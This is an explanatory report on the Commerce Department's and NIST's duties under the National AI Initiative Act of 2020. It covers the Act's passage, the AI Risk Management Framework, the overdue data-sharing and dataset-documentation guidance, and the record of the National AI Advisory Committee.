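# The Commerce Department's Duties under the National AI Initiative Act of 2020

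## How Congress gave the Commerce Department duties on AI

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (the 2020 Act) is a US federal law that set up the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative (the Initiative), a government-wide program of AI research and coordination, and divided the work among several agencies. It took effect on January 1, 2021, as Division E of Public Law 116-283, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021. The Department of Commerce's duties are mostly writing guidance, convening experts and helping to develop standards.

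Commerce is the cabinet department for trade and economic growth, and it also houses scientific agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurements and technical standards and has no general power to regulate. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) forecasts the weather and studies the oceans. Congress gave most of Commerce's AI work to NIST by adding section 22A to that agency's founding statute. The 2020 Act does not mention an AI testing center like the one that has operated within NIST since 2023.

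The 2020 Act authorizes $64 million for NIST, but NIST cannot spend it until Congress provides the money through a separate law, called an appropriation. An authorization only permits the government to spend a sum on a program. The yearly defense act is an authorization, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2021 National Defense Authorization Act*, it provides no budget authority, which is the legal power to commit federal funds.

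The National AI Initiative Act is a law on civilian research, but Congress passed it as part of a defense act, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Most bills fail because they don't get time on the floor. By December 2020, however, the Senate had passed an NDAA in each of the past 59 years, according to the Senate Republican Policy Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for FY2021, Conference Report* (2020). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) described the NDAA in *Legislative Roundup End of Year Sprint Includes Major AI Proposals* as the one bill that Congress treats as "must-pass" every year. Sponsors of other bills therefore try to attach their texts to it.

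### From an executive order to a veto override

NIST had begun work on AI standards before Congress required it to. On February 11, 2019, President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, on maintaining American leadership in AI. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, to produce within 180 days a plan for federal involvement in developing AI technical standards. NIST published the plan that August. An executive order binds agencies only until a president revokes it, and it cannot authorize new funding.

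The first legislation came from the Senate in May 2019, when Senator Martin Heinrich and colleagues introduced S. 1558, the *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act*. Heinrich also drafted it as an amendment to that year's defense bill. The amendment would have added a title on AI to the end of the bill's first division, and its stated purpose was to speed up research for economic and national security. The amendment failed, but a year later Congress passed AI legislation as part of a defense bill. Another Senate bill, S. 3891, was introduced in June 2020 and combined instructions to NIST on technical standards with a research program.

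The law's text comes mainly from a House bill, H.R. 6216. Representatives Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat who chaired the House Science Committee, and Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, its senior Republican, introduced it with four cosponsors on March 12, 2020. The bill as introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), opened with nine findings. Two bear directly on NIST. One was that the federal government did not clearly understand what AI could do, and the other was that nobody had adequate standards or benchmarks for judging AI systems before and after deployment.

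The AI legislation entered the defense bill, H.R. 6395, through the House Armed Services Committee. At that committee's drafting session on July 1, Representative Kendra Horn of Oklahoma offered an amendment on AI. The amendment drew on H.R. 6216, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairwoman Johnson and Ranking Member Lucas Applaud Passage AI Initiative* (2020). The session's log, published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2020), lists it in a package with many unrelated items, including one on chemical and biological threats. The House passed the defense bill on July 21 by 295 votes to 125.

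Two days later the Senate passed its own defense bill by 86 to 14, with no equivalent AI text. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents academic and industrial computing researchers, had endorsed H.R. 6216. CRA's *Update on AI Bills in Congress* (2020) called the House's inclusion of the AI text a major win, but CRA still had to lobby to keep it. When the chambers pass different versions of a bill, a conference of members from both settles on one text, which each chamber then accepts or rejects whole. The House moved to open a conference on November 18, and the Senate agreed on December 2. On December 3 the conferees released their text, which included the AI Initiative. Its survival had been unclear, according to CRA's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act Inches Closer to Passage* (2020).

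The House approved the conference text on December 8 by 335 to 78, and the Senate approved it on December 11 by 84 to 13, according to the vote record in LegiScan's *US HB6395*. Trump vetoed the bill on December 23 for stated reasons that did not include AI. In his veto message, he objected that the bill did not change Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. He also objected to the renaming of military bases that honored Confederate figures and to limits on troop withdrawals.

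Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the members voting in each chamber. The House voted 322 to 87 to override on December 28, and the Senate voted 81 to 13 on New Year's Day, according to Inside Global Tech's *AI Update Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance* (2021). That Congress ended two days later, and its unfinished bills expired, so if the override had failed, the next Congress would have had to start over to pass the AI provisions. The votes are weak evidence of what members thought about AI, because in both the conference and override votes, members could not accept or reject the AI division separately from the rest of the defense act.

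### What changed between the bill and the law

H.R. 6216 and the enacted text share a name, a structure and many sentences. The differences that matter most for Commerce are in appointments to the advisory committee, the instructions to NIST, and funding.

H.R. 6216 would have had the Secretary of Energy set up the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (the Advisory Committee), a panel of outside experts who advise the President. The Secretary would have had to consult only the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Under the enacted law, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), the Secretary of Commerce sets up the Advisory Committee. In addition to the director, the Secretary must consult the Secretaries of Defense, Energy and State, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. The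 longer list fits a broader shift toward including defense and intelligence agencies. The enacted law also adds the Defense Department to the definition of "agency head" and makes coordinating civilian, military and intelligence work on AI a purpose of the Initiative. The statute includes no reason for choosing Commerce over Energy.

Congress kept NIST's main deadline of two years to write a voluntary risk management framework, which became the AI Risk Management Framework (the Framework). H.R. 6216 referred to reducing risks *to* AI systems, but the law refers to reducing risks *from* them, which shifts the focus from protecting the technology to protecting people from it. The law also covers how developers build trustworthy systems, while the bill covered only assessing them and mitigating risks. Congress loosened other requirements, so the case studies no longer have to be specific to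 a sector, and alignment with international standards is required "as appropriate" rather than "to the fullest extent possible."

Under H.R. 6216, a single piece of guidance, due within a year, would have covered both data sharing and the documentation of datasets about people. The law splits this into two assignments with the same one-year deadline and extends the documentation practices to datasets used to train AI systems generally.

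The most consequential change may be from "shall" to "may." H.R. 6216 required the NIST director to support measurement research on trustworthy AI, including its safety and robustness, to produce datasets, and to take part in voluntary consensus standards (technical standards that users agree on in an open process and that are binding only if another law or a contract requires them). The enacted law permits the director to do these things but doesn't require it. Congress partly made up for this with new obligations on NIST as an institution, including to support standards for trustworthy AI and for testing AI systems for bias, and to participate in setting AI standards. But those obligations are broad, and the detailed list of research topics is optional.

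Congress also softened provisions for agencies other than NIST. H.R. 6216 would have required applicants for research grants from the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department to submit an ethics statement. Under the law, those agencies only have to report to Congress on options for such a requirement.

The bill put NIST's tasks in a standalone provision, which the director would carry out "as part of the Initiative." Congress also moved these tasks into NIST's founding statute, as section 22A, and dropped those words. The bill as introduced had no end date for the Initiative. Congress added one, ten years after January 1, 2021, but section 22A has no end date of its own.

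H.R. 6216 and the final law authorize the same amounts for NIST: $64 million for fiscal year 2021, rising by about 10% a year to $93.7 million for 2025, for a total of $390.72 million. The law adds $10 million for a NOAA center that was not in H.R. 6216. Over the same five years, it authorizes about $4.8 billion for the National Science Foundation's AI work and $1.15 billion for the Energy Department's. The Act assigns Commerce most of the guidance-writing and authorizes about 6% of the total money for it.

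### The duties and powers in full

The table follows the current U.S. Code for section 22A. Officials must carry out the duties marked "shall" but can choose whether to use the powers marked "may." The statute's deadlines run from January 1, 2021, and the table converts them to dates.

| Section | Who acts | Task | Verb | Deadline | Money authorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5103 (15 U.S.C. 9413) | A Commerce representative | Co-chair the interagency committee, in yearly rotation with the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department | Shall | None | None stated |
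| 5104 (15 U.S.C. 9414) | Secretary of Commerce | Establish and charter the Advisory Committee, seek recommendations on members and appoint them | Shall | None for setting it up; its first report due January 1, 2022 | None stated |
| 5201 (15 U.S.C. 9431) | Secretary of Commerce | Fund AI research institutes | May | None | No sum; depends on appropriations |
| 5301, as section 22A(a) | NIST | Advance AI standards and methods; support risk mitigation, trustworthiness standards and bias testing | Shall | None | $390.72 million for all of section 22A, fiscal years 2021–2025 |
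| Section 22A(b) | NIST director | Support research, datasets, institutes and voluntary standards; make contracts | May | None | Same sum |
| Section 22A(c) | NIST director | Work to develop the Framework, and update it periodically | Shall | January 1, 2023, for the first version | Same sum |
| Section 22A(d) | NIST | Take part in developing AI standards and specifications | Shall | None | Same sum |
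| Section 22A(e) | NIST director | Develop guidance on voluntary data sharing | Shall | January 1, 2022 | Same sum |
| Section 22A(f) | NIST director | Develop best practices for documenting training datasets | Shall | January 1, 2022 | Same sum |
| Section 22A(g), added in 2022 | NIST director | Establish testbeds for AI systems | May | None | Same sum |
| 5302 (15 U.S.C. 9441) | NIST director | Consult stakeholders on section 22A work; allow public comment as appropriate | Shall | None | None stated |
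| 5303 (15 U.S.C. 9442) | NOAA administrator | Establish an AI center and run an agency-wide program through it | Shall | None | $10 million, fiscal year 2021 |
| 5303(g) (15 U.S.C. 9442(g)) | NOAA administrator | Withhold the center's models or data to protect national security | May | None | None stated |

Nothing in the table gives Commerce the power to make a company test, change or withhold an AI system. When the department deals with industry, it consults, offers guidance or makes agreements.

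The interagency committee in the first row coordinates the Initiative. The director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy is its permanent co-chair and selects an agency representative each year to fill the other seat. Commerce's influence on the committee depends a good deal on whether it holds that seat. The committee had to write a strategic plan for federal AI research within two years of January 1, 2021, and must renew it at least every three years. It also proposes a joint budget for the Initiative each year. H.R. 6216 would have included NIST in the rotation and listed 18 bodies as members, including Commerce and NIST. The law includes the department in the rotation instead of NIST and leaves the rest of the membership to agreement between the White House office and each agency.

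The research institutes are partnerships among universities, companies, government laboratories and other organizations. Each focuses on one sector, such as health or manufacturing, or on a problem common to many sectors, such as trustworthiness. Congress told the National Science Foundation to set up the program and allowed Commerce and every other agency to fund institutes too. Awards last five years, can be renewed for five more after a competitive review, and go only to institutes in the United States. Section 22A gives Commerce a second, separate authority by letting the NIST director support institutes that advance measurement science and standards.

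Section 5302 requires the NIST director to seek the views of university researchers, companies, civil society groups, and state, tribal and local governments before issuing guidance, along with those of specialists in social science, ethics and law. The director must provide for public comment only "as appropriate," so NIST need not run the formal notice-and-comment procedure that regulators follow for binding rules.

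As of September 2026, the U.S. Code listed only one amendment to section 22A, made by the CHIPS and Science Act of August 9, 2022, a law on semiconductor manufacturing and research. The amendment added the power to establish testbeds, which are controlled settings for trying out AI systems. These include testbeds that look for vulnerabilities and for conditions under which a system might fail, malfunction or come under attack. This is the closest that section 22A comes to describing a testing program, and the wording is again "may," so the testbeds are optional. A companion provision, now in title 42 of the U.S. Code, builds on the 2020 Act with further AI work for NIST, including more scientific staff and research infrastructure. Section 22A authorizes no funding for any year after 2025.

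### The definition of artificial intelligence

Other lawmakers reuse the 2020 Act's definition of artificial intelligence more readily than any other part of it. The Act defines artificial intelligence as a "machine-based system" that can, for objectives people have defined, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments." Under the definition, the system takes in information from machines and humans to perceive an environment, turns what it perceives into a model by automated analysis, and uses the model to work out options for information or action. This wording was already in H.R. 6216 and closely tracks a definition adopted in 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich democracies.

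The definition depends on what a system does with its inputs. It sets no threshold of computing power or ability, so both a program that scores loan applications and the most capable language model can qualify. That breadth suits a research and standards law, which imposes no burdens on the systems it covers, but a regulator would probably want a narrower definition. The drafting also leaves a small gap, because the definition applies to the division that contains the Initiative, while section 22A is in NIST's older statute and has no definition of its own. Applying the definition to section 22A is natural, since Congress enacted the two together, but it is an inference.

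President Biden used the act's definition of AI in Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, on safe and trustworthy AI. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* reprints the order beneath the definition. The order also added a narrower term, "dual-use foundation model," for large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and three days later signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American AI leadership, which uses the same definition. A bill in Congress on voluntary AI standards and testbeds also uses it. Some later statutes instead cite a longer definition from the defense act for fiscal year 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* treats the 2020 definition as one example among several and notes that no single definition is widely accepted.

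## What NIST was told to write: the AI Risk Management Framework and the data guidance

Section 22A requires NIST to produce three documents: guidance on voluntary data sharing, best practices for documenting training datasets, and the AI Risk Management Framework. The first two were due by January 1, 2022, and the Framework by January 1, 2023. NIST published the Framework 25 days late. There is no sign that it has finished the other two.

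### The Framework duty, clause by clause

Section 22A(c), as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, requires the NIST director to "work to develop, and periodically update" a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI systems. The director must do this with other public and private organizations, including the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department. Read literally, the two-year deadline applies to working on a framework, so a director who was still drafting on January 1, 2023, could claim to have complied. The section also sets no interval for updates, so it is hard to tell when one is overdue.

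Congress required the Framework to have six features. It must provide standards, guidelines, best practices and procedures for developing trustworthy AI systems, assessing their trustworthiness and mitigating their risks. It must establish common definitions and characterizations for aspects of trustworthiness, twelve of which the statute lists, including safety, privacy, robustness, fairness, bias and ethics. It must also provide case studies of organizations using it, align with international standards where appropriate, and incorporate voluntary consensus standards and industry best practices. Finally, it may not require anyone to use specific information or communications technology products.

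### How NIST wrote it

NIST began with a request for information in the Federal Register (2021) on July 29, 2021, and later extended the response deadline to September 15. It held a first workshop in October and released a first full draft on March 17, 2022, according to the law firm Wiley's *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework*. In December 2021, NIST published a concept paper and said it aimed to release version 1.0 "in early 2023," so it was planning a year ahead to publish at or after the framework's deadline.

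A second workshop accompanied the March draft, and NIST took comments on the draft until April 29. In August, NIST released a second draft and a companion playbook of suggested actions, which Edwards (2022) covers in *NIST Solicits Comments on Draft AI Risk Management Framework, Playbook*. NIST released the finished document on January 26, 2023, according to the project's main web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

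### How the Framework works

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. It leaves each organization to set its own risk tolerance, meaning the amount of risk it is ready to bear, subject to existing laws and professional rules. Its one firm recommendation is that when a system presents unacceptable risk, for instance because severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organization can manage the risk.

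NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- validity and reliability
- safety, so that the system does not endanger people, property or the environment
- security against attacks, and resilience when something unexpected happens
- accountability and transparency
- explainability and interpretability
- protection of privacy
- fairness, which includes keeping harmful bias under control

Validity and reliability come first because NIST considers them necessary for trustworthiness. A system must do its intended job and keep doing it. NIST also distinguishes between transparency (what happened in a system), explainability (how the system reached a decision), and interpretability (why it reached that decision and what the output means for the user). The characteristics can conflict. When data are sparse, for example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate. NIST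 leaves such tradeoffs to the organization, which should resolve them openly and give its reasons.

The practical part of the Framework, the Core, has four functions. "Govern" covers an organization's policies, responsibilities and culture. "Map" establishes what a system is for and whom it could affect. "Measure" covers testing and monitoring, and "manage" covers decisions about the risks that testing reveals. NIST divides the functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each describing an outcome, such as "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." Users may select the items that suit their needs and resources rather than treat the list as a checklist.

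NIST suggests hiring as one use for which the Framework could be adapted. For example, a company might want to buy software to rank job applicants. Under the govern function, it finds out which employment and privacy laws apply, makes an executive responsible for the decision, and plans for a failure of the vendor's system. Under the map function, it records that the software will suggest whom to interview but will not make hiring decisions. It also records who could lose out from errors, what the software cannot judge, and how recruiters will oversee it. The company should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

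Under measure, the company tests the software on applications like those it expects to receive, and people who did not build the system help with the assessment. They check its accuracy, security and privacy risks, and compare results for different groups of applicants. Suppose the software consistently ranks people lower if they have taken time off to care for relatives. Under manage, the company decides whether to fix the problem, restrict the software's use, accept the risk, or abandon the purchase and keep its human screeners. If it goes ahead, it keeps monitoring the software, gives applicants a way to appeal, and makes sure someone can switch the system off.

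The Framework gives the company no numerical limit for differences between groups, so two employers could work through the same items with the same software and reach opposite decisions. This follows from NIST's choice to write for organizations of every size and sector, and it limits how much an outsider can infer from the statement that a company "follows" the Framework.

### The published Framework against the statute

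Version 1.0 does well against most of the six required features. Its weakest point is the case studies.

| Required feature | What NIST published | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standards and practices for developing, assessing and mitigating | Four functions with 72 outcomes, plus a playbook of suggested actions | Met, at a general level |
| Common definitions of trustworthiness | Seven characteristics covering most of the twelve listed properties; the main text has no separate definition of ethics or verification | Partly met |
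| Case studies of implementation | None in the main text; a companion website has examples from organizations that use the Framework | Partly met, outside the document |
| Alignment with international standards, as appropriate | Definitions from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development | Met |
| Use of voluntary consensus standards and best practices | ISO standards supply many definitions; NIST also points to its existing cybersecurity guidance | Met, mostly for definitions |
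| No required products | No product requirements | Met |

NIST acknowledges in the Framework that experts do not agree on robust ways to measure AI risk and trustworthiness. An item on evaluating fairness therefore sets a goal, but the organization still has to find a method.

### Updates and the 2025 instruction

NIST has added to the Framework mainly through profiles, which apply it to a particular technology, sector or use. Executive Order 14110 had called for guidance on generative AI, and NIST released a profile on it on July 26, 2024. On April 7, 2026, NIST published a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. Neither document changed the text of version 1.0. In 2023, NIST promised to review the Framework regularly and to hold a review with formal public input by 2028.

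The White House asked for a revision sooner. In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to NIST's *Executive Summary*, a web edition of the Framework's opening pages. The plan can guide NIST, which answers to the President, but it cannot amend a statute, so what NIST may delete depends on what section 22A requires.

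Section 22A mentions none of the three subjects, so NIST may remove passages about them. The clearest candidate is a category under govern that gives priority to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. Another is an item under map that calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context. There is less to delete on misinformation and climate change, because the main text of version 1.0 names neither. Under the closest item, organizations assess the environmental impact of training and managing models. The generative AI profile may contain more to remove. An unsigned reference page, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, lists information integrity and environmental impacts among the profile's twelve risks. However, NIST's summary of the instruction mentions only the Framework.

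The Framework must continue to cover fairness, bias and ethics, because the U.S. Code lists all three among the properties it "shall" define or characterize. A separate clause requires NIST to support standards for testing training data and AI applications for bias. NIST has room to change the Framework's definitions. Version 1.0 describes fairness as including "concerns for equality and equity," and a revision could drop "equity" or adopt a narrower idea of equal treatment.

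The difficult cases lie between these two. Comparing a system's results across demographic groups is a common way to look for bias, so an editor who treated every mention of such groups as a reference to diversity could leave a definition of bias with little practical use. The statute does not clearly forbid that. Congress could object through hearings or spending bills, but a lawsuit would probably be hard to bring because few people could show that a change to voluntary guidance had injured them.

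The revision appears to be unfinished. An August 2026 copy of NIST's web edition describes a revised version as "in progress," and *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026), a private cross-reference to the Framework, still used version 1.0 on November 10. NIST's renamed AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the Framework under its old name when NIST updated the page on September 30, 2026. NIST has also begun using the new term in its publications, including a draft report on attacks against "SI systems" issued on November 9. The new term does not change NIST's duty, which the statute defines in terms of artificial intelligence.

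### Does voluntary guidance matter?

Critics object that the Framework is voluntary, so a company can ignore it or adopt only the easy parts without breaking any federal law. NIST wrote in version 1.0 that using the Framework would not by itself create the accountability or incentives that good risk management needs. Many members of Congress, though, like that it is voluntary. "Congress likes NIST because NIST doesn't issue regulations," Thomas Leithauser, a legal analyst at the information company Wolters Kluwer, told News From The States. Legislators of both parties praised the Framework at hearings while Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

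Defenders reply that other laws can give voluntary guidance legal force. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025, offers a defense to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework. When NIST revises the profile, it changes one of the benchmarks in Texas law without a vote by the Texas legislature.

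Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, as signed in 2024, went further by requiring organizations that use high-risk AI systems to run a risk management program and making the Framework one of the benchmarks for judging whether a program was reasonable. Legislators postponed the law before it took effect, so the 2024 text shows how a state can use the Framework but may not reflect what Colorado now requires. Private companies and government agencies can similarly use contracts to require their suppliers to follow the Framework.

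There is little evidence of how much organizations use the Framework. News From The States reported that many technology companies follow it, which suggests some influence but is not a measurement. NIST collects examples from organizations that have built on the Framework, but these cannot show what share of organizations use it or how thoroughly. Even a count of adopters would not show how much of the Framework they apply, because they can choose which items to use. Better evidence would come from testing whether AI systems become more trustworthy when their developers use the Framework. NIST planned such an evaluation in 2023, but there is no sign of published results.

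### The two data duties

Developers need data to train AI systems, and much of it belongs to companies or agencies that have little reason to share it. Section 22A(e) therefore required the NIST director to develop guidance to help industry, federally funded research centers and federal agencies set up voluntary data sharing arrangements. The guidance had to include options for partnerships that would give each party an incentive to share.

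Section 22A(f) required the director to develop best practices for datasets used to train AI systems, including standards for metadata, the information that describes a dataset. The metadata should cover where the data came from, why someone created the dataset, which uses are authorized, and which populations it includes or leaves out. With this metadata, the company in the hiring example could check whether the software's training data included applicants like its own. The director also had to develop standards for the privacy and security of datasets about people.

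There is no sign that NIST published either document by the January 2022 deadline. NIST's web page *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, last updated in March 2026, lists the agency's duties under the 2020 Act but omits these two. The page is only a summary, so the omission does not prove that NIST did no work on them. NIST's *A Report to Congress*, dated March 1, 2022, two months after the data deadline, describes the Framework duty in detail, but the body of the report mentions no finished data guidance. However, that report was about a different assignment, the federal plan for AI standards.

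The closest match for the data sharing duty is a workshop that NIST held with the National Science Foundation on May 21, 2021. It brought together officials who manage federal data, researchers working on privacy and security techniques, and AI researchers who wanted to use the data, to look for secure ways to open up federal datasets. But a workshop is not guidance, and this one focused on the government's own data, while the statute also covers data held by industry. *Artificial Intelligence with Open and Scaled Data Sharing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, by Bom, Davis and colleagues, describes a later workshop that NIST supported on data sharing in that industry.

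The apparent gap affects another part of the 2020 Act. Under the U.S. Code, the National Science Foundation must advise its grant recipients on data sharing consistent with the standards NIST develops under section 22A(e). If NIST never developed any, NSF has no such standards to follow. Outside groups have continued to ask for them. In health care, the Federation of American Scientists' *Establish Data-Sharing Standards for the Development of AI Models in Healthcare* describes a "hodgepodge" of sharing arrangements with no single federal protocol, and urges NIST to set technical and governance standards.

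NIST has made more progress on dataset documentation, though years late. In July 2026 it released a first public draft of guidance and templates for documenting AI models and datasets, and invited comments until September 16. The templates are meant to make the documentation consistent and comparable, according to MLex's *NIST seeks input on draft version of US AI documentation standards* (2026). NIST calls the document a "zero draft," a proposal it will give to a private standards organization, which can change it before adopting it as a voluntary consensus standard.

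The draft came out four and a half years after the statutory deadline and only partly matches section 22A(f). NIST says it covers public documentation of models and datasets, including lists of the fields that a document should or could contain. That fits the metadata requirement well, but NIST's description does not mention standards for the privacy and security of data about people, which the statute also requires. NIST presents the draft as part of a pilot project to speed up standard-setting and does not connect it to the 2020 Act on the project page.

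Section 22A has no penalty for a missed deadline, so Congress would have to press NIST or legislate again. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved two closely related bills, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. One would require NIST to write voluntary guidelines for making federal data more accessible for AI training. The other would have NIST run a pilot program to develop voluntary resources for documenting AI models. The 2020 duties cover data sharing by industry as well as government, and the documentation of datasets rather than models, so neither bill would simply repeat them. NIST would have to do the new work in addition to the old unless Congress also amends section 22A.

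## The bodies Commerce was told to create: the National AI Advisory Committee and NOAA's AI center

The 2020 Act also required Commerce to create the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) and an AI center at NOAA. NAIAC produced 33 documents between May 2023 and October 2024. It still exists in law, but there is no sign that it has met since January 2025.

### How the Advisory Committee is supposed to work

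Before appointing the committee's members under section 5104, the Secretary of Commerce must seek recommendations from Congress, industry, nonprofit organizations, scientific bodies, and the defense and law enforcement communities. The committee advises the President and the National AI Initiative Office, the White House office that supports the Initiative. The Secretary therefore chooses these advisers to the President and can let the committee dwindle without any decision by the President.

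The U.S. Code requires the National AI Advisory Committee to have members who represent universities, companies in different sectors, nonprofit and civil society groups (including civil rights and disability rights organizations), and federal laboratories. It also provides for geographic diversity.

About half of the committee's thirteen subjects concern the Initiative itself, such as its progress, management, balance of funding and strategic plan. The rest are broader and include American competitiveness, the workforce, international cooperation, and legal responsibility when an AI system breaks the law. Another is the state of the science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence." The Act does not define that term, which usually means AI able to match people at most intellectual work.

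The committee's chair must also set up a subcommittee on law enforcement. The statute directs the subcommittee to advise the President on bias, data security, ways for the government to adopt AI while limiting abuse, and legal standards for privacy, civil rights and disability rights. On bias, Congress asked whether police use of facial recognition takes ethics into account and needs more oversight or limits. But NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) requires the full committee to agree to the subcommittee's advice first, so the subcommittee can do little when the committee is inactive.

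The charter specifies details that the statute leaves open. The committee has 9 to 35 unpaid members, who generally serve three-year terms at the Secretary's discretion. Those appointed for their own expertise are subject to federal conflict-of-interest laws and must disclose their finances every year. NIST provides the equivalent of two full-time staff and estimates other costs at about $750,000 a year. A NIST employee must call or approve every meeting and approve its agenda.

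### What the exemption protects

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs panels of outside experts who advise the executive branch. Section 14 ends a committee after two years unless an official renews it or another law sets a different term. The National Archives, for example, has had a committee on freedom of information since 2014, and the Acting Archivist renewed its two-year charter in 2026.

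Congress exempted the Advisory Committee from the two-year renewal cycle in section 14, so officials could not end it simply by not renewing it. Commerce established the committee in September 2021, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. Without the exemption, it would have come up for renewal in September 2023 and again in September 2025, when the Trump administration was closing other committees.

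The statute also protects the committee by ordering Commerce to establish it. A Secretary may close a "discretionary" committee, which an agency sets up by choice, but cannot close this one unless Congress repeals the requirement. The current charter, filed on September 13, 2024, lapses after four years, and Commerce would then have to renew it to keep complying with section 5104.

Neither protection guarantees a working committee. The Secretary can dismiss members or leave seats empty, and NIST can decline to call meetings. The charter requires at least two meetings a year, but section 5104 sets no minimum. The section's only recurring deadline is for a report at least every three years.

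### The record from 2022 to 2025

The first report was due on January 1, 2022, when the committee had no members. Commerce named the first 27 on April 14, 2022, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*. Miriam Vogel of the nonprofit EqualAI became chair and James Manyika of Google vice chair. Other members came from Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and NVIDIA, from universities such as Stanford and Cornell, and from the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions. None of the 27 was listed as affiliated with a federal laboratory, although the statute requires the perspective of those laboratories. Commerce scheduled the first meeting for May 4, 2022.

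The first report is dated May 2023, about 16 months after the deadline, and the committee announced it on June 22, according to Nextgov's *First AI advisory committee report stresses getting regulatory balance right* (2023). It contained 14 objectives and 24 actions. Among other things, the committee wanted the White House to encourage agencies to use NIST's Framework and to build up the federal AI workforce. The committee also pointed out that the part of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division focused on AI had a single attorney in fiscal year 2022, according to Nextgov's *President's AI advisory committee says the government needs clearer leadership* (2023).

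In its second year, the committee met in public nearly every month, according to NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Year Two Insights Report* (2024). The archive in NIST's *NAIAC* (2025) lists 19 sets of recommendations from August 2023 to September 2024. In one, the committee proposed a system for reporting harmful AI incidents, similar to the reporting of side effects from medicines. Others dealt with government purchasing, AI literacy, and the new AI safety institute at NIST. No title in the archive mentions artificial general intelligence. The closest documents are findings on the potential future risks of AI and a statement on existential risk, both from October 2023. In the statement, the committee warned that attention to existential risks should not distract from AI's existing risks and opportunities.

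The law enforcement subcommittee got its members in April 2023, almost a year after the parent committee first met. Its members included an assistant police chief from Miami and the head of AI at Palantir, a data analysis company with government customers. Several recommendations on policing aimed to tell the public more about the AI that agencies use. Federal agencies publish inventories of their AI systems, and in February 2024 the committee recommended narrowing the inventories' exceptions for sensitive law enforcement uses and for common commercial products. It also asked for public policies on the use of high-risk AI and for public summaries of how often agencies use it. The subcommittee's chair, University of Florida law professor Jane Bambauer, explained that if people learn only that an agency has facial recognition, some will imagine constant surveillance and others will assume rare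 and careful use, according to Biometric Update's *US AI advisory wants more disclosure on facial recognition use*.

In September 2024, the National AI Advisory Committee recommended that the White House budget office require federal law enforcement agencies to field-test AI tools, following a checklist, under the conditions in which officers would use them. An agency could skip the tests if another agency had already tested the tool under the same policy and in similar conditions. Agencies would have to publish their test plans and results even if they decided against the tool. The committee can only make recommendations, though the headline of Biometric Update's article, *Federal law enforcement must now conduct transparent standardized AI field testing*, presents them as a binding rule.

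That same month Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed four more members, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Names New National AI Advisory Committee Members* (2024). They were Aneesh Chopra, the first US chief technology officer; Beth Cobert, a former acting head of the federal personnel office; Angie Cooper of the nonprofit Heartland Forward; and Christopher Howard of Arizona State University.

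On January 28, 2025, eight days after President Trump returned to office, the committee approved a report for his administration with recommendations in ten areas, including the workforce, education, health, science, small business and law enforcement. In the draft, NAIAC (2025) proposed a national AI literacy campaign, a version of the Framework for schools, and a shared federal process for testing AI models, based on the one agencies already use for cloud computing. It also asked for more money for NIST and its AI safety institute. The committee tied its proposals to Trump's first-term orders on AI and asked to meet his officials. The draft wrongly states that Trump signed the 2020 Act on December 20, 2019. He vetoed it in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto.

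### Did the advice change anything?

The committee's best claim to have influenced policy concerns chief AI officers, who coordinate each agency's use of the technology. The committee's summary of its work, NAIAC (2024), lists them among the recommendations that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 put into practice. The timing fits, since the order came five months after the committee's first report. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, yet *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review by Congress's audit agency, GAO, still lists having a chief AI officer among agencies' current requirements. However, the evidence that the committee's recommendation led to the requirement is the committee's own account, and White House staff could have reached the same idea on their own.

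The committee also takes credit in its summary for the National AI Research Resource, a program to give researchers computing power and data. This claim is weaker, because the committee was supporting a project already under way. Before the committee existed, the 2020 Act had created a task force to study such a resource, and the National Science Foundation launched a pilot in 2024.

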